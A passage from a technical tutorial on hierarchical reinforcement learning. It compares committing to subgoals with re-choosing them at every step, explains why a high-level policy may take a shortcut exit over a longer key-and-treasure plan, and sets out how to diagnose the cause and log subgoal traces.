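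The policy in the top row goes left, and its first subgoal is the square just above the lower left corner. If the event moves the agent two squares up, past the subgoal, call-and-return makes it walk back to the subgoal and lose the two steps it had gained. If the agent can choose a subgoal again at every step, it carries on instead. The trips where the agent is moved up then take 10 steps instead of 12, and the average is 11.

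Under the policy in the bottom row, the agent goes right. It steps onto the lower right corner and, if the event doesn't occur, steps off and on again until the event carries it up. On average it reaches the upper right corner after three steps and the goal after eight. The same policy does very badly under call-and-return, because even when the event carries the agent to the top, it walks back down to the subgoal it had already chosen. The trip then takes 14 steps.

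Commitment therefore loses four steps in total. Choosing a subgoal again at every step with the original policy recovers one of them (the execution part), and retraining the high-level policy recovers the other three (the policy part).

#### When choosing at every step is best

Liu and Jing prove that choosing again at every step does at least as well as any other schedule if two conditions hold. The high-level policy must be optimal for the schedule under which it learned, with the low-level policies held fixed. The hierarchy must also have only two levels, or else every choice open to a lower task must be open to the top task. The proof further assumes bounded rewards and some minimum chance that the task ends at each step.

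The result makes sense because the agent can still choose to continue with its current subgoal. If its values are correct, it switches only when that increases its expected return. In a deeper hierarchy, however, a middle-level task may have its own reward, and extra chances to choose can then reduce the return on the top-level task.

An agent with two levels and a fixed list of subgoals meets the second condition automatically. The first is harder to meet, since trained networks only approximate the best values. If two subgoals have nearly equal values and the approximation errors vary from square to square, an agent that chooses at every step could switch back and forth between them, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

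#### Changing the schedule after training

The easiest remedy is to train an agent as usual and change only how it runs afterwards. Liu and Jing tested this with HAC, one of the two algorithms from the threshold experiments. In a randomised version of a task in which a four-legged robot walks to a target, choosing the subgoal again at every step raised the success rate from 49.1% to 72.1%, averaged over 10 runs. In the ordinary version and two other robot tasks, the gain was only two or three percentage points. The change probably helps most where random events often disrupt a plan.

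They also used Option-Critic, a method that learns its own options, in a four-room grid with two kinds of random event. A "slip" moves the agent to a random neighbouring square, and a "teleport" moves it to a random square anywhere in the grid. With eight options and events one time in three, the average numbers of steps to the goal were:

| Random event | Call-and-return | Choosing at every step | Choosing at every step, and trained for it |
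|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Teleport | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

The order was the same in all 12 combinations of event type, probability and number of options. Some averages are rough, especially with four options, where policies trained in the same way could differ by dozens of steps. In a simulated running task, an agent that switched late in training to choosing at every step scored 0.5% higher with two options and 7.4% higher with eight. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

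The agents in the last column still collected their experience under call-and-return, but both levels learned from it differently. After every primitive action, the program applied the usual high-level update with k = 1, as if the high-level policy had chosen its option for that one step and could now choose again. The options' updates also changed, because the value credited to an option when it ended now came from these new high-level estimates.

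Choosing the subgoal again at every step from the start of training worked less well. It interrupts the low-level policy before it reaches its subgoals, leaving it few completed attempts to learn from. It also breaks up the long, consistent stretches of behaviour that help the agent explore. Liu and Jing therefore recommend committing to each subgoal while the agent gathers experience, and letting it switch subgoals freely once it is trained.

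A low-level policy may still struggle if an agent starts switching subgoals only after training. It might have learned to reach Treasure from the open door but never from halfway along the corridor to the key. Liu and Jing saw signs of this when they froze the options before retraining the high-level policy. The agent usually did worse than when both levels kept learning.

### Choosing how long to commit

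Running each subgoal to completion is a sensible default when training with a written list of subgoals. After training, whether to switch early depends on the environment and the kind of subgoal. In the key-and-treasure task without chance events, an agent with correct values gets 2.74 whether it chooses a subgoal 3 or 60 times, because it needs the key, the open door and the treasure, in that order.

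When subgoals are only places on the way, committing to reach each one can make the route longer. In an example from the 1999 options paper by Sutton, Precup and Singh, an agent crosses a landscape using controllers that each take it to a landmark. Visiting every landmark on the route takes 600 steps. If the agent can switch to the next controller before it reaches a landmark, it cuts the corners and needs 474.

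#### Interruption

Sutton, Singh and colleagues, in *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, had already treated the problem as how to switch well among ready-made controllers. The usual rule, as Klissarov and colleagues describe it, is to interrupt subgoal o in state s if Q(s, o) < V(s), meaning some other choice is worth more than carrying on. If the options stay fixed and the values are correct, this rule never does worse than call-and-return. The rule works only if the initiation sets let the agent choose the new subgoal partway through an attempt.

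The agent doesn't have to check at every step whether to keep its subgoal. Klissarov and colleagues describe a setting k, the number of steps between checks, which runs from 1 to the full length of the subgoal. Frequent checks take more computation. If the high-level policy is a large language model that needs a second per decision, a 60-step episode requires a minute of decision time at k = 1 and six seconds at k = 10. But at k = 10 the agent notices an event up to nine steps late, and 4.5 steps late on average. Each step of delay reduces the reward's value by about 1% at γ = 0.99, and by up to twice that if the agent has to walk back.

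Unlimited interruption can cause a different problem if the agent is still learning its options. Klissarov and colleagues warn that the agent may learn to end every option after one step, which turns it back into a flat one.

A penalty for each new subgoal discourages needless switching. For example, an agent could switch only if the new subgoal is worth at least 0.1 more than the current one. When the door swings open in the earlier example, turning round is worth 3.52 and fetching the key first is worth 2.88, so the agent would still switch, but it would ignore small differences caused by errors in its estimates. The right margin depends on the size of those errors, which a designer can estimate by comparing several trained agents.

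#### A fixed period

Some agents keep each subgoal for a set number of steps. In *When to Re-Plan*, Chadha (2026) varied this number, P, in a neural network that solves visual puzzles from the ARC collection. The network works on a puzzle by repeatedly updating its internal state rather than by acting in an environment. Its slower upper module sets a direction for those updates that lasts for P steps.

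With P = 1, the network's error was 1.674, slightly worse than the 1.640 of a network with no subgoals. The error was 1.638 at P = 2, reached its lowest value of 1.544 at P = 3, and stayed at or below 1.590 up to P = 8. Chadha concludes that changing subgoals too often does more harm than keeping them somewhat too long.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. Five repeat runs at P = 3 averaged 1.595 with a standard deviation of 0.045, so the typical advantage over having no subgoals is about one standard deviation. These are also errors on the training data, and on a separate set of puzzles the error fell only from 2.316 to 2.308. The pattern does fit Nachum and colleagues' finding that robots usually explored better when they kept a target for longer. But we can't infer the best number of steps for an agent that fetches keys from the best number in a puzzle-solving network.

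A fixed period suits subgoals with no clear end, such as SOL's Health option, but is awkward for a subgoal like Key. If the period were 15 steps and the key were 20 steps away, the agent would have to choose Key twice to reach it, and would then keep following that subgoal for 10 steps after getting the key.

#### Choosing the time as well as the subgoal

In some tasks, an agent can do worse by reaching its subgoal too soon. Gürtler, Büchler and Martius designed HiTS for such tasks (*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals*, 2021). Its high-level policy chooses a subgoal and how many steps later the agent should be there. The low-level policy receives a reward of 1 only if the agent is at the subgoal at that moment. Control then returns to the high level whether or not the agent succeeded.

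Setting a time for each subgoal also makes training more stable. HAC rewards its low level for reaching subgoals as fast as possible, so the low level gets faster as it learns. If the task involves a moving platform or a flying ball, a sequence of subgoals that once had the right timing stops working. With HiTS, each subgoal takes the time set by the high-level policy, even as the low level improves.

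In Platforms, a game where the agent must set a platform moving at the right moment to use it later, HiTS reached a success rate of about 86%. HAC levelled off at around 40%, and a flat agent made no progress. Some HAC runs found a solution but lost it as the low level sped up. Giving HAC a clock and subgoals with deadlines made it worse, because the agent kept pursuing subgoals whose deadlines had passed until it hit the time limit.

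HiTS also learned to return about 40% of the balls in a simulated tennis task, where HAC improved at first and then declined. Results in both tasks varied a lot between runs. On standard tasks without such timing problems, HiTS was competitive with HAC.

Gürtler and colleagues point out that a hierarchy can be recursively optimal and still far from the best policy. The Drawbridge task, which involves a ship with no brakes, is an example. HAC's low level learned to reach each subgoal quickly, as it was trained to do, so the agent could no longer wait for the bridge to open and ended with a lower return than the flat agent. Timing may not have been HAC's only problem, because in the later threshold experiments it did far better on Drawbridge with a stricter test for reaching a subgoal.

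A designer can add timing to a fixed list by pairing each subgoal with a few durations. Four subgoals with four durations each make 16 choices, which slows the high-level policy's search. This is probably worthwhile only if something in the environment moves on its own schedule. If the agent just has to wait occasionally, adding a fifth subgoal such as "door guard has left" is simpler.

#### The effect on the trace

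Choosing again at every step makes a trace longer and harder to read. The plan for the treasure takes three rows under call-and-return, but 60 if the program records every decision. Merging consecutive rows with the same subgoal reduces the 60 rows to three if the agent never switches partway through a subgoal.

If the door swings open at step 5, the merged trace has two rows: "Key, 5 steps, interrupted" and "Treasure, 35 steps, reached". That is still easy to follow, but the first row doesn't show why the agent stopped pursuing the key. To show that, the program would also have to record the values of both subgoals when the agent switches. If an agent alternates between Key and Exit because of small errors, merging can't shorten its trace, because every change adds a row. In Liu and Jing's corridor, the subgoal is always five steps ahead, so an agent that chooses at every step gets a new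 subgoal each time it moves and may reach the goal without completing any of them.

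## Why the high-level policy takes shortcuts, and how to find the cause

An agent that leaves by the exit in every episode may have learned that the exit is its best choice, or it may never have found the treasure. In both cases, its trace is the single row "Exit, 10 steps, reached".

Exit is the best choice if no other sequence of subgoals has a higher expected return, given the task's reward, the discount factor and the low-level policy's current skills. In that case, more training of the high-level policy will only make the agent choose Exit more consistently. To get a different result, the designer has to change the reward, the discount factor or the skills. If the treasure plan has a higher expected return and the agent still chooses Exit, the fault lies in the high-level policy's training.

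### When the exit is worth more

Discounting alone can make the exit the better choice. At γ = 0.99, Exit is worth 0.904 and the treasure plan 2.736. At γ = 0.95, they are worth 0.599 and 0.230, so Exit is better even if every subgoal succeeds. The treasure's reward is five times the exit's but arrives 50 steps later, so the treasure plan is better only if γ⁵⁰ > 1/5, which means γ must be above 0.968.

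The comparison changes as the agent gets closer to the treasure. Once the agent has the key, with γ at 0.95, carrying on is worth 0.643 and Exit is worth 0.599. The same policy would leave at once from the usual start but go for the treasure if the episode began with the key in hand. An agent that had never found the treasure would leave in both cases.

Unreliable skills have a similar effect. The plan needs three subgoals in a row to succeed, so if each succeeds with probability p, the plan is worth 2.736 × p³ at γ = 0.99 and beats Exit only when p is above about 0.69. Because p is cubed, raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the chance of completing the plan from 51% to 73%. Lu and colleagues saw the same compounding in SCOPE, their agent for the crafting game TextCraft, where each gain in the subgoal success rate brought a larger gain in finished games than the one before.

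Discounting and unreliability add up, so a less reliable agent needs a higher discount factor before the treasure is worth the trip:

| Subgoal reliability | Discount factor at which the plan and Exit are equal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.968 |
| 0.9 | 0.974 |
| 0.8 | 0.981 |
| 0.7 | 0.989 |
| below 0.585 | none: Exit always wins |

These figures assume discounting per time step. h-DQN discounts once per decision, which at γ = 0.99 makes Exit worth 1 and the perfect plan worth 4.90. The reliability threshold then falls from 0.69 to about 0.59, almost the same as with no discounting. An agent with p = 0.65 should therefore go for the treasure, which is worth 1.35. Under per-step discounting, the same agent should exit, because the treasure plan is worth only 0.75 and Exit is worth 0.90. Each choice is correct under its own rule, since the two rules define different tasks.

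Discounting per decision does no harm if every decision lasts equally long. With subgoals of different lengths, it makes the agent's preference depend on how the designer divided up the task. In *Strict Subgoal Execution*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a discount factor of only 0.4 per decision for simulated robots whose high-level policy picks target positions. They chose it to favour direct routes with few subgoals, and it worked better than the other values they tried. In the key-and-treasure task, this factor would make Exit worth 1 and the treasure plan worth 0.80. If the designer merged Door into Treasure, the plan would have two decisions instead of three and be worth 2.00, although the agent would walk the same path. The problem doesn't arise in Hwang and colleagues' key-collecting tasks, which offer no small reward for leaving early.

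### When training hides a better plan

Suppose γ is 0.99 and every subgoal succeeds, so Exit is clearly the wrong choice. A high-level policy that picks randomly among the unreached subgoals, and can try again after a wasted attempt, still ends at the exit in seven out of eight episodes.

A random policy would find the treasure once in eight episodes, which is often enough to learn from, but the policy doesn't stay random. If all its estimates start at zero, the first trip to the exit gives Exit the highest estimate. Suppose the agent then picks the subgoal with the highest estimate 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. If its network has also generalized the preference for Exit to states where the agent has the key or the door is open, the agent will reach the treasure only about once in 22,000 episodes.

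The high-level policy's preference for Exit may have been correct when it formed, because Exit is worth more than the plan while the low-level policy is still unreliable. If the preference persists after the low-level policy improves, it is a learning failure.

A policy can also fail to learn the plan because the state leaves out something it needs. The flat agent had this problem in Kulkarni and colleagues' six-state chain. If the state doesn't record whether the agent holds the key, the high-level policy cannot learn to choose Door only after Key. In their key-collecting tasks, Hwang and colleagues add a flag to the state for each key.

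#### Records that leave out failures

Some training methods produce a different shortcut, in which the high-level policy skips the intermediate subgoals and chooses one that the low-level policy cannot reach. Hindsight relabelling can cause this because it replaces the chosen subgoal in the record with whatever the agent reached.

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem in Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), the algorithm also used in the threshold experiments. HAC's high-level policy receives a reward of −1 for each subgoal that leaves the agent short of its final goal and 0 for the one that reaches it, so the best plan has the fewest subgoals. Since relabelled records contain no failures, the high-level policy learns to propose the shortest path of subgoals it has found, even if the low-level policy can't yet follow it.

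For example, a robot might reach its goal using two subgoals through a narrow gap or three by a wider route. It usually gets stuck in the gap but has made it through a few times by luck. Without discounting, the relabelled records give the gap a value of −1 and the wider route −2, so the policy keeps sending the robot to the gap.

Levy and colleagues consider another flaw more serious. If the low-level policy has at most H steps per subgoal, the agent never reaches a subgoal more than H steps away, so no relabelled record lists one as the choice. The network's estimates for these distant subgoals are therefore guesses. If a guess is high, the high-level policy proposes that subgoal, and the relabelled records contain nothing to correct the estimate.

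The same gap in the records would affect a fixed list. An agent that chooses Treasure at the start of the key-and-treasure task runs to the time limit without reaching anything on the list. If the program stores only relabelled attempts, this failure leaves no record under the name Treasure. The network learns from other episodes that Treasure has a value of 3.89 when the door is open, and it may apply some of that value to states where the door is closed. The ordinary semi-Markov update avoids this problem because it records the attempt as "Treasure, 30 steps, no reward" and lowers the estimate.

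#### Subgoal testing

HAC's remedy is to test some of the subgoals as it goes along.

1. After the high-level policy proposes a subgoal, the program decides at random whether to test it. In the experiments, it did so 30% of the time.
2. During a test, the low-level policy must follow its current best behaviour exactly, without the random variation it normally adds in order to explore.
3. If the agent misses the subgoal within H steps, the program stores a record with the subgoal as originally proposed and a reward of −H.
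4. The discount factor in that record is 0, so the value of the state where the agent ended up plays no part.

A subgoal that is always out of range has only penalties on record, so its estimate falls to −H. A subgoal the agent can already reach passes its tests, and its estimate hardly changes. Some subgoals, such as the narrow gap, are usually missed by the present low-level policy but could be reached by a better one. Their estimates become an average of the relabelled value and the penalty. With H = 20, the high-level policy chooses the wider route once penalties make up more than about one in 19 of the gap's records. Levy and colleagues expect relabelled records to far outnumber penalties, so testing may not always be enough to change the choice.

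The HAC paper also compared its subgoal tests with two alternatives, using three-level agents. Agents without any testing always learned to set unrealistic subgoals and gave them high value estimates. Agents penalized for every miss, including misses caused by exploratory noise, did much worse than those with HAC's tests. This is probably because noise makes distant subgoals harder to reach, so the policy learned to set very close ones and needed longer sequences of them.

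For small problems where the estimates are stored in a table, Levy and colleagues leave out the tests and start every estimate at a very low value, so that an untried subgoal never looks attractive. This would be a poor choice for the key-and-treasure task, because low starting values make the first trip to the exit so decisive.

#### Rewards for using fewer subgoals

SCOPE's training favours short plans by design. After the high-level policy, or manager, has learned to copy subgoals from example games, it practises in a model of the game. The program keeps only the successful attempts and trains the manager to make the same choices more often. Each choice in an attempt with l subgoals has a weight of 1/l, so a choice in a two-subgoal plan counts twice as much as one in a four-subgoal plan.

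TextCraft has only one goal per game, so this rule can favour a shorter route to the right item but not an easier item. In a task with several rewards, it could favour a smaller reward that takes fewer choices to reach. If reaching the exit counted as a success, the single choice of Exit would have a weight of 1 and each choice in the treasure plan a weight of 1/3. The treasure's larger reward would not affect these weights.

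SCOPE's manager also learned to avoid subgoals that its low-level policy often failed to reach, and this made the agent better. Lu and colleagues tested a version that followed a fixed sequence of achievable subgoals taken from successful example games, and it finished 24% of games. An agent trained on the same kind of subgoals, but with a manager that could change the plan, finished 58%. Part of the difference must come from the manager's ability to recover after a failure, which the fixed sequence lacked. A designer who saw only that the manager had departed from the expert's order might have tried to correct behaviour that was helping.

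### A similar error in language-based decision models

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) found a similar preference for the easier subgoal in models that had not learned the task from reward. The paper studied decision models, which take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. It tested three models built for this purpose and three uses of general language models on ALFWorld, a text-based household environment.

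Some ALFWorld tasks have two subgoals that the agent can complete in either order, such as putting two pencils in a drawer. Others require a set order, such as heating a mug and then putting it on a table. A model called JEV completed 70.8% of the tasks with two independent subgoals but only 14.7% of those with ordered ones. In many of the failures, the agent put the mug down unheated.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues collected 116 states in which the agent stood at the destination holding an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool. Putting the object down took one action, while the required step took several. JEV gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6% to actions towards the required step. They then removed the placement from the goal, so that "put a heated mug on the side table" became "heat a mug", and changed nothing else. The probability of actions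 towards the required step rose to 77.6%, and the probability of putting the object down fell to 2.5%. All six models shifted in the same direction.

The models could therefore identify the required step, but the easier subgoal led them to skip it. Telling them to consider possible dependencies between the requirements changed their success rates by −2.8 to +5.2 percentage points. Adding a worked example about a mug helped some models more. One model's success rate rose from 41.7% to 58.3%, but JEV's rose only from 19.0% to 24.1%, and the strongest model's fell from 89.7% to 85.3%.

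The parallel with a high-level policy is only partial. These models choose single text actions rather than options that last many steps, and the experiment had no discount factor or unreliable low-level policy. Putting the mug down also doesn't end the episode or earn a reward, whereas Exit does both. But removing the competing subgoal is an easy test to copy. If a key-and-treasure agent chooses Key, Door and Treasure in order when Exit is unavailable, it has learned the sequence, so the shortcut must come from how it values that sequence against exiting.

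### Finding the cause

The easiest check is to read the high-level policy's value estimates for every available subgoal at the start, with the key in hand and with the door open, and to count the training records behind each one. An estimate of 0.1 for Treasure with the door open means little if the agent has never been in that state. If the estimate for Key at the start is 2.7 and the agent still chooses Exit, the problem is probably in the code that selects the subgoal, which may, for example, be excluding Key by mistake or still picking at random.

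The designer next forces the long plan by having the agent attempt Key, Door and Treasure in that order, with learning and exploration switched off, and averages the discounted return. If the average is above Exit's 0.904, the high-level policy has failed to learn the better plan. If it is below, Exit is the right choice for now.

About 100 episodes are usually enough. At p = 0.9 the plan returns 1.99 on average, with a standard error of 0.12 over 100 episodes. The test needs far more data close to the threshold. At p = 0.7 the average is 0.94, and separating that from 0.90 by two standard errors would take around 6,000 episodes. But the agent loses little by choosing wrongly in that case.

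If the forced plan does badly, the designer should measure the reliability of each subgoal separately, since one weak skill may be responsible. With reliabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30, the agent completes the plan 27% of the time, less than the 33% it needs to beat Exit at γ = 0.99. Some of the attempts should start from the states that the previous subgoal leaves behind, because otherwise the test would overestimate the plan's chances. Lu and colleagues found that SCOPE's low-level policy failed mostly when it started with an unusual inventory, which was the result of earlier subgoals gone wrong.

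The last step is to vary the discount. The times and rewards recorded in the forced episodes are enough to recalculate the return for any discount factor, so this requires no new training at first. If the plan's return is lower than the shortcut's at 0.95 but higher at 0.99, discounting is the cause. If the agent was trained with one discount per decision, the designer should also recalculate the return that way. A short retraining run with the new discount factor can then show whether the policy changes its choice.

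| Estimate for Key at the start | Average return of the forced plan | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Above Exit | Above Exit | Error in how the program makes the choice |
| Below Exit | Above Exit | Too little exploration, outdated records or missing information in the state |
| Below Exit | Below Exit, with many failed subgoals | Low reliability |
| Below Exit | Below Exit, with few failed subgoals | Discounting |

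The causes can also occur together. An agent may have a low discount factor and also have stopped exploring when its skills were poor, so it is worth repeating the forced plan after each repair.

### Remedies and their side effects

If discounting is the cause, the designer can raise the discount factor, but that changes how the agent discounts every delay. A wasted 30-step attempt reduces the value of what follows by 79% at γ = 0.95 and by only 26% at γ = 0.99. If reliability is the cause, the agent needs more practice at the weak subgoal, preferably in episodes that start just before it. This remedy has the fewest side effects because it makes the long plan better instead of making Exit look worse.

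#### Restricting when subgoals may be chosen

Barring Exit until the door is open forces the agent to try for the treasure. This lowers the agent's return if the low-level policy isn't yet reliable enough. At p = 0.6, the treasure plan is worth 0.59, about a third less than the 0.90 the agent could get without the restriction. The designer can reduce this loss by barring Exit only during part of training, so that the agent gains experience with the long plan and can then choose whether to follow it.

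A more general restriction is to allow only nearby subgoals. Zhang, Guo and colleagues proved in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that this need not reduce performance if the agent can generate any position as a subgoal. When the high-level policy chooses every k steps, it can replace a distant subgoal with one at most k steps away that leads to the same k actions. The proof assumes an optimal low-level policy, a deterministic environment and a path from every state to every other.

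Their agent trains a network to estimate which positions it can reach within k steps, and adds a penalty to the high-level policy's training when that policy proposes a subgoal outside that range. In three tasks, including one where the agent fetches a key and opens a chest, the penalty worked better than giving the high-level policy a negative reward for distant subgoals, as HAC does. The method also worked when the researchers added random noise to a simulated robot's position.

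The proof doesn't apply to a fixed list of subgoals, because the list has no closer subgoal that could replace Key. In the key-and-treasure task, a limit of 15 steps would leave Exit as the only subgoal within reach at the start, so a rule meant to prevent bad subgoals would force the high-level policy to take the shortcut. The task also violates the assumption about paths between states, because the agent cannot return after leaving through the exit.

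#### Penalising subgoals the agent cannot reach

Strict Subgoal Execution (SSE), Hwang and colleagues' method, goes further than subgoal testing by ending the episode when the robot misses a subgoal and recording a return of zero for the high-level policy. SSE also keeps a second record, with credit for the last waypoint the robot reached. In the hardest key task, a four-legged robot had to collect two keys in order and then walk to a goal, with up to 3,000 steps per episode. The trained agent needed three high-level decisions. When the researchers replaced these records with hindsight relabelling or an ordinary replay memory, the agent failed to learn the task.

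Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that ending the episode at the first failure can make the policy too cautious. In the key-and-treasure task, failure already ends the episode. Suppose instead that a failed attempt only used up 30 steps and the agent could try again. The treasure plan would then be better than Exit at any reliability above 0.37, but under SSE's training rule the threshold would still be 0.69. An agent with p = 0.5 would learn to take the exit and get 0.90, although it could get 1.37 by retrying the treasure plan until it succeeded.

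SSE also makes the low-level policy's route planner avoid places where the robot often fails. It multiplies the planned length of a step into such a place by up to five times the failure rate, so a step with a 40% failure rate counts as twice as long. The robot still goes through a dangerous gap if there is no other way. In the more complex tasks, using 10 or 20 instead of five could send the robot on long detours.

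#### Rewarding progress

Extra rewards for reaching Key and Door make the long plan more attractive, but they can change which plan is best. Suppose the agent gets an extra reward of 1 for the key, and p is 0.6. The treasure plan now appears worth 1.08, so the agent chooses it over Exit, and the agent's return from the actual task falls from 0.90 to 0.59. If the agent can drop the key and pick it up again, it may also learn to keep doing so.

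Potential-based shaping avoids both problems. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and the agent receives an extra reward of

γᵏ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a subgoal that takes it from state s to state s′ in k steps. In the key-and-treasure task, the potential could be 0 at the start, 2 with the key and 4 with the door open. The first successful attempt at Key then brings an immediate 1.64, more than Exit is worth, so the agent has a reason to try it again. The extra rewards cancel out over the whole episode as long as the potential is 0 wherever an episode can end. The plan is still worth 2.74 and Exit 0.90. For the same reason, this kind of reward can't help when Exit is the optimal choice.

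*S3* applies the same principle to its penalty on subgoals with unpredictable outcomes, using a potential that depends on both the state and the chosen subgoal. The pull towards a safe subgoal such as Exit should then affect what the agent tries first, but not which plan is best. This is guaranteed only if the agent adds the potential back to its estimates when it chooses a subgoal. The method should help most when the only route to the goal passes through a few difficult states, and less in open environments.

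A model can also judge progress, but it needs to be given what happened next. Liu and colleagues used JEV to score each action in a recorded ALFWorld episode by whether it had helped achieve the goal. In one episode, the agent put a mug in a cabinet, took it out again, heated it and put it back. Given only the episode up to each action, JEV scored the premature placement 0.79 and opening the microwave 0.20. A reward based on those scores would have reinforced the shortcut. Given the whole episode, JEV scored the same two actions 0.60 and 0.76.

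They then used such scores to train a small language model on ALFWorld. With rewards only for completed tasks, the model succeeded 72.8% of the time. Adding JEV's scores for each action, based on the whole episode, raised this to 82.9%. When JEV scored whether the task would succeed instead of whether the action had helped, the success rate was 69.3%, because every action in an episode got nearly the same score. These rewards are not potential-based, so they could change which policy is best.

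#### Exploring more

More exploration is the right fix only if the forced plan beats Exit. In SSE, a separate exploration policy collects part of the experience. It picks the final goal a third of the time, the subgoal with the highest estimate a third of the time, and a rarely visited area otherwise. Removing this policy made the results worse in every environment where Hwang and colleagues tested the change. The ordinary high-level policy also had to keep choosing at random 20% of the time in the two-key task, compared with 10% elsewhere, because the agent had more intermediate steps to discover.

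Exploration can be simpler with a list of four subgoals. With a fully random high-level policy for the first 100 episodes, the agent would reach the treasure about 12 times if every subgoal succeeds, but only once or twice if each succeeds with probability p = 0.5, so the low-level policy should be trained first. Optimistic starting values, which cancelled the benefit of options in Jong and colleagues' four-room grid, are also less of a problem here because the agent has few choices to rule out.

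Exploration can put misleading shortcuts in the traces even when it has worked. An agent that still picks at random in 10% of its decisions after training will sometimes choose Exit with the door already open, even though Exit doesn't have the highest estimated value. The designer should switch off random choices before collecting traces, or mark them in the record.

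## Recording and reading a subgoal trace

The one-row trace "Exit, 10 steps, reached" records what the agent chose, but not the other available subgoals or their estimated values. A program can store this information at every high-level decision with very little overhead, since a 60-step episode may contain only three such decisions. The estimates are much harder to recover later because they keep changing as long as the agent learns.

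### What to log at each decision

Here is a full log of the long plan in the key-and-treasure task, for an agent that has learned the correct values. The four middle columns are the policy's value estimates for each subgoal.

| State before | Chosen | Key | Door | Treasure | Exit | Steps | How it ended | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no key, door closed | Key | 2.74 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 0.90 | 20 | reached | has key, door closed |
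| has key, door closed | Door | – | 3.34 | 2.47 | 0.90 | 15 | reached | has key, door open |
| has key, door open | Treasure | – | – | 3.89 | 0.90 | 25 | reached, episode over | at treasure |

A dash marks a subgoal the agent has already reached and can't choose again. Door and Treasure each have a value of 2.02 at the start, even though the agent can't reach either yet, because it can choose one, waste 30 steps, and still follow the long plan afterward.

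The "state before" should include everything the high-level policy received as input. In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2024), the high-level policy receives the ordered list of subgoals completed so far as well as the state of the environment. If a log left out that list, the agent might seem to make different choices in identical situations.

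The "chosen" column should hold the original choice, copied before any relabelling. Han and colleagues' training program, for example, replaces the chosen subgoal in its records with the one the agent completed. Each row should also mark whether the program chose the subgoal at random.

The log should have separate labels for attempts that end because the agent reached the subgoal, ran out of time or switched to another subgoal, or because the episode ended. Frequent time-outs suggest a weak skill or a missing prerequisite, while frequent switches suggest that the high-level policy's choices are unstable. Readers can check the label against the "state after", which also records side effects, such as the agent ending up in another room after a failed attempt at Treasure.

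Some information applies to the whole log: the discount factor, the time limits, the exact completion tests, the stage of training, and whether the agent was still learning. Without the discount factor, for example, a reader can't tell whether 0.90 is the right value for Exit.

### Why a short list of names is easy to read

Klissarov and colleagues point out that not all hierarchical methods produce behaviour that people can interpret. Their example of interpretable behaviour is a robot with skills such as "reach the stairs", which an observer can follow much more easily than the forces at its joints. People can also correct the robot at the level of these skills.

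A set of four subgoals is small enough for a reader to learn quickly. The low-level policy may find better routes to the key during training, but the completion test for the Key subgoal stays the same, and anyone can rerun it on the stored states. A program can also count how often each subgoal's name occurs in the trace.

All of this is harder when subgoals are vectors. *DHP* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2025) describes an agent that finds its way through 25 rooms using subgoals in a learned space. The program judges a subgoal to be within reach if simulating the low-level policy for a fixed number of steps ends in a state whose similarity to the subgoal exceeds a threshold. A log of this agent's subgoals would be rows of numbers, and two subgoals at the same doorway could have slightly different vectors. A reader would have to group the vectors before counting anything, and the counts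 would depend on the grouping.

Subgoals written as free text are easier to read than vectors but harder to count than subgoals from a fixed list. *Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) trains one version of a language model to write subgoals and another to carry them out. In one household task, the first subgoal is to retrieve a credit card, with a note that it is probably in a drawer. This is easy to understand, but a counting program would have to count "find the card" as the same subgoal. The model that carries out the subgoal also decides when it has finished, so "reached" in its log would be its own judgement, not the result of a separate test.

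### Three traces of the key-and-treasure task

#### Key, Door, Treasure

If the completion tests work, this trace shows that the agent had the key at step 20, opened the door at step 35 and reached the treasure at step 60. It does not show that the policy has learned the plan, since a policy that picks at random among the unreached subgoals produces the same trace once in 24 episodes. The designer may also have imposed the order by making Door and Treasure unavailable until their prerequisites were met. In that case, the policy only had to choose another subgoal over Exit three times.

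If a row of the log has values only for Key and Exit, the designer had barred the other two subgoals. If all four have values close to those in the table above, the policy has learned that the treasure is worth the trip and that skipping the key wastes time. The policy could still be following a fixed order regardless of whether the door is open. The designer can test this by running some episodes in which the door is already open.

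A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. An agent that reaches each subgoal only 70% of the time still completes the plan in about a third of its attempts.

#### Exit

This trace shows only that the agent chose Exit and reached it. Exit may have been the right choice, the policy may never have learned a better plan, or the program may have picked Exit at random. If the program picks at random in 10% of decisions, about one episode in 40 will begin with a random choice of Exit.

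Suppose the log marks the choice as deliberate and gives Key a value of 0.74. That value would be correct for an agent with perfect skills that has never found the treasure but has learned that it can fetch the key and then leave. It would also be about right for an agent that knows about the treasure but reaches each subgoal only 65% of the time. The designer can tell these agents apart by checking the value of Door when the agent has the key. It will be below Exit's 0.90 if the agent has never found the treasure, and about 1.4 if its skills are unreliable. A one-row trace does not include that state, so the designer has to look at other episodes or feed the state to the network directly.

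#### Treasure (timed out) twice, then Key, Door, Treasure

With a time limit of 30 steps, this agent reaches the treasure at step 120, and the episode is worth 1.50 instead of 2.74. The trace shows that the agent can complete the long plan and that it twice chose Treasure without having the key.

The agent's switch to the key after two failed attempts at Treasure doesn't by itself show that it realised it needed the key. In this task, a timed-out attempt leaves the state unchanged, so a policy with fixed estimates that always picks the highest value would have kept choosing Treasure until the episode was cut off. Either the estimates changed between attempts or the policy doesn't always pick the highest value.

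The agent may still have been learning. If its estimate for Treasure at the start was 2.85 and its learning rate was 0.1, the estimate would fall to 2.78 after one failure and 2.70 after two, just below Key's 2.74. This decline would appear in the log. If Key had the highest value all along and the log marks both choices of Treasure as random, the cause was exploration. With 10% random choices, this happens in only about one episode in 1,600, so several such traces among 100 episodes would need another explanation. If the values stayed the same and the choices were not random, the policy may be sampling subgoals from probabilities instead of choosing the one with the highest value. If the values changed without any learning, the policy is probably using an input missing from the log, such as the number of steps so far.

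### Summaries over many episodes

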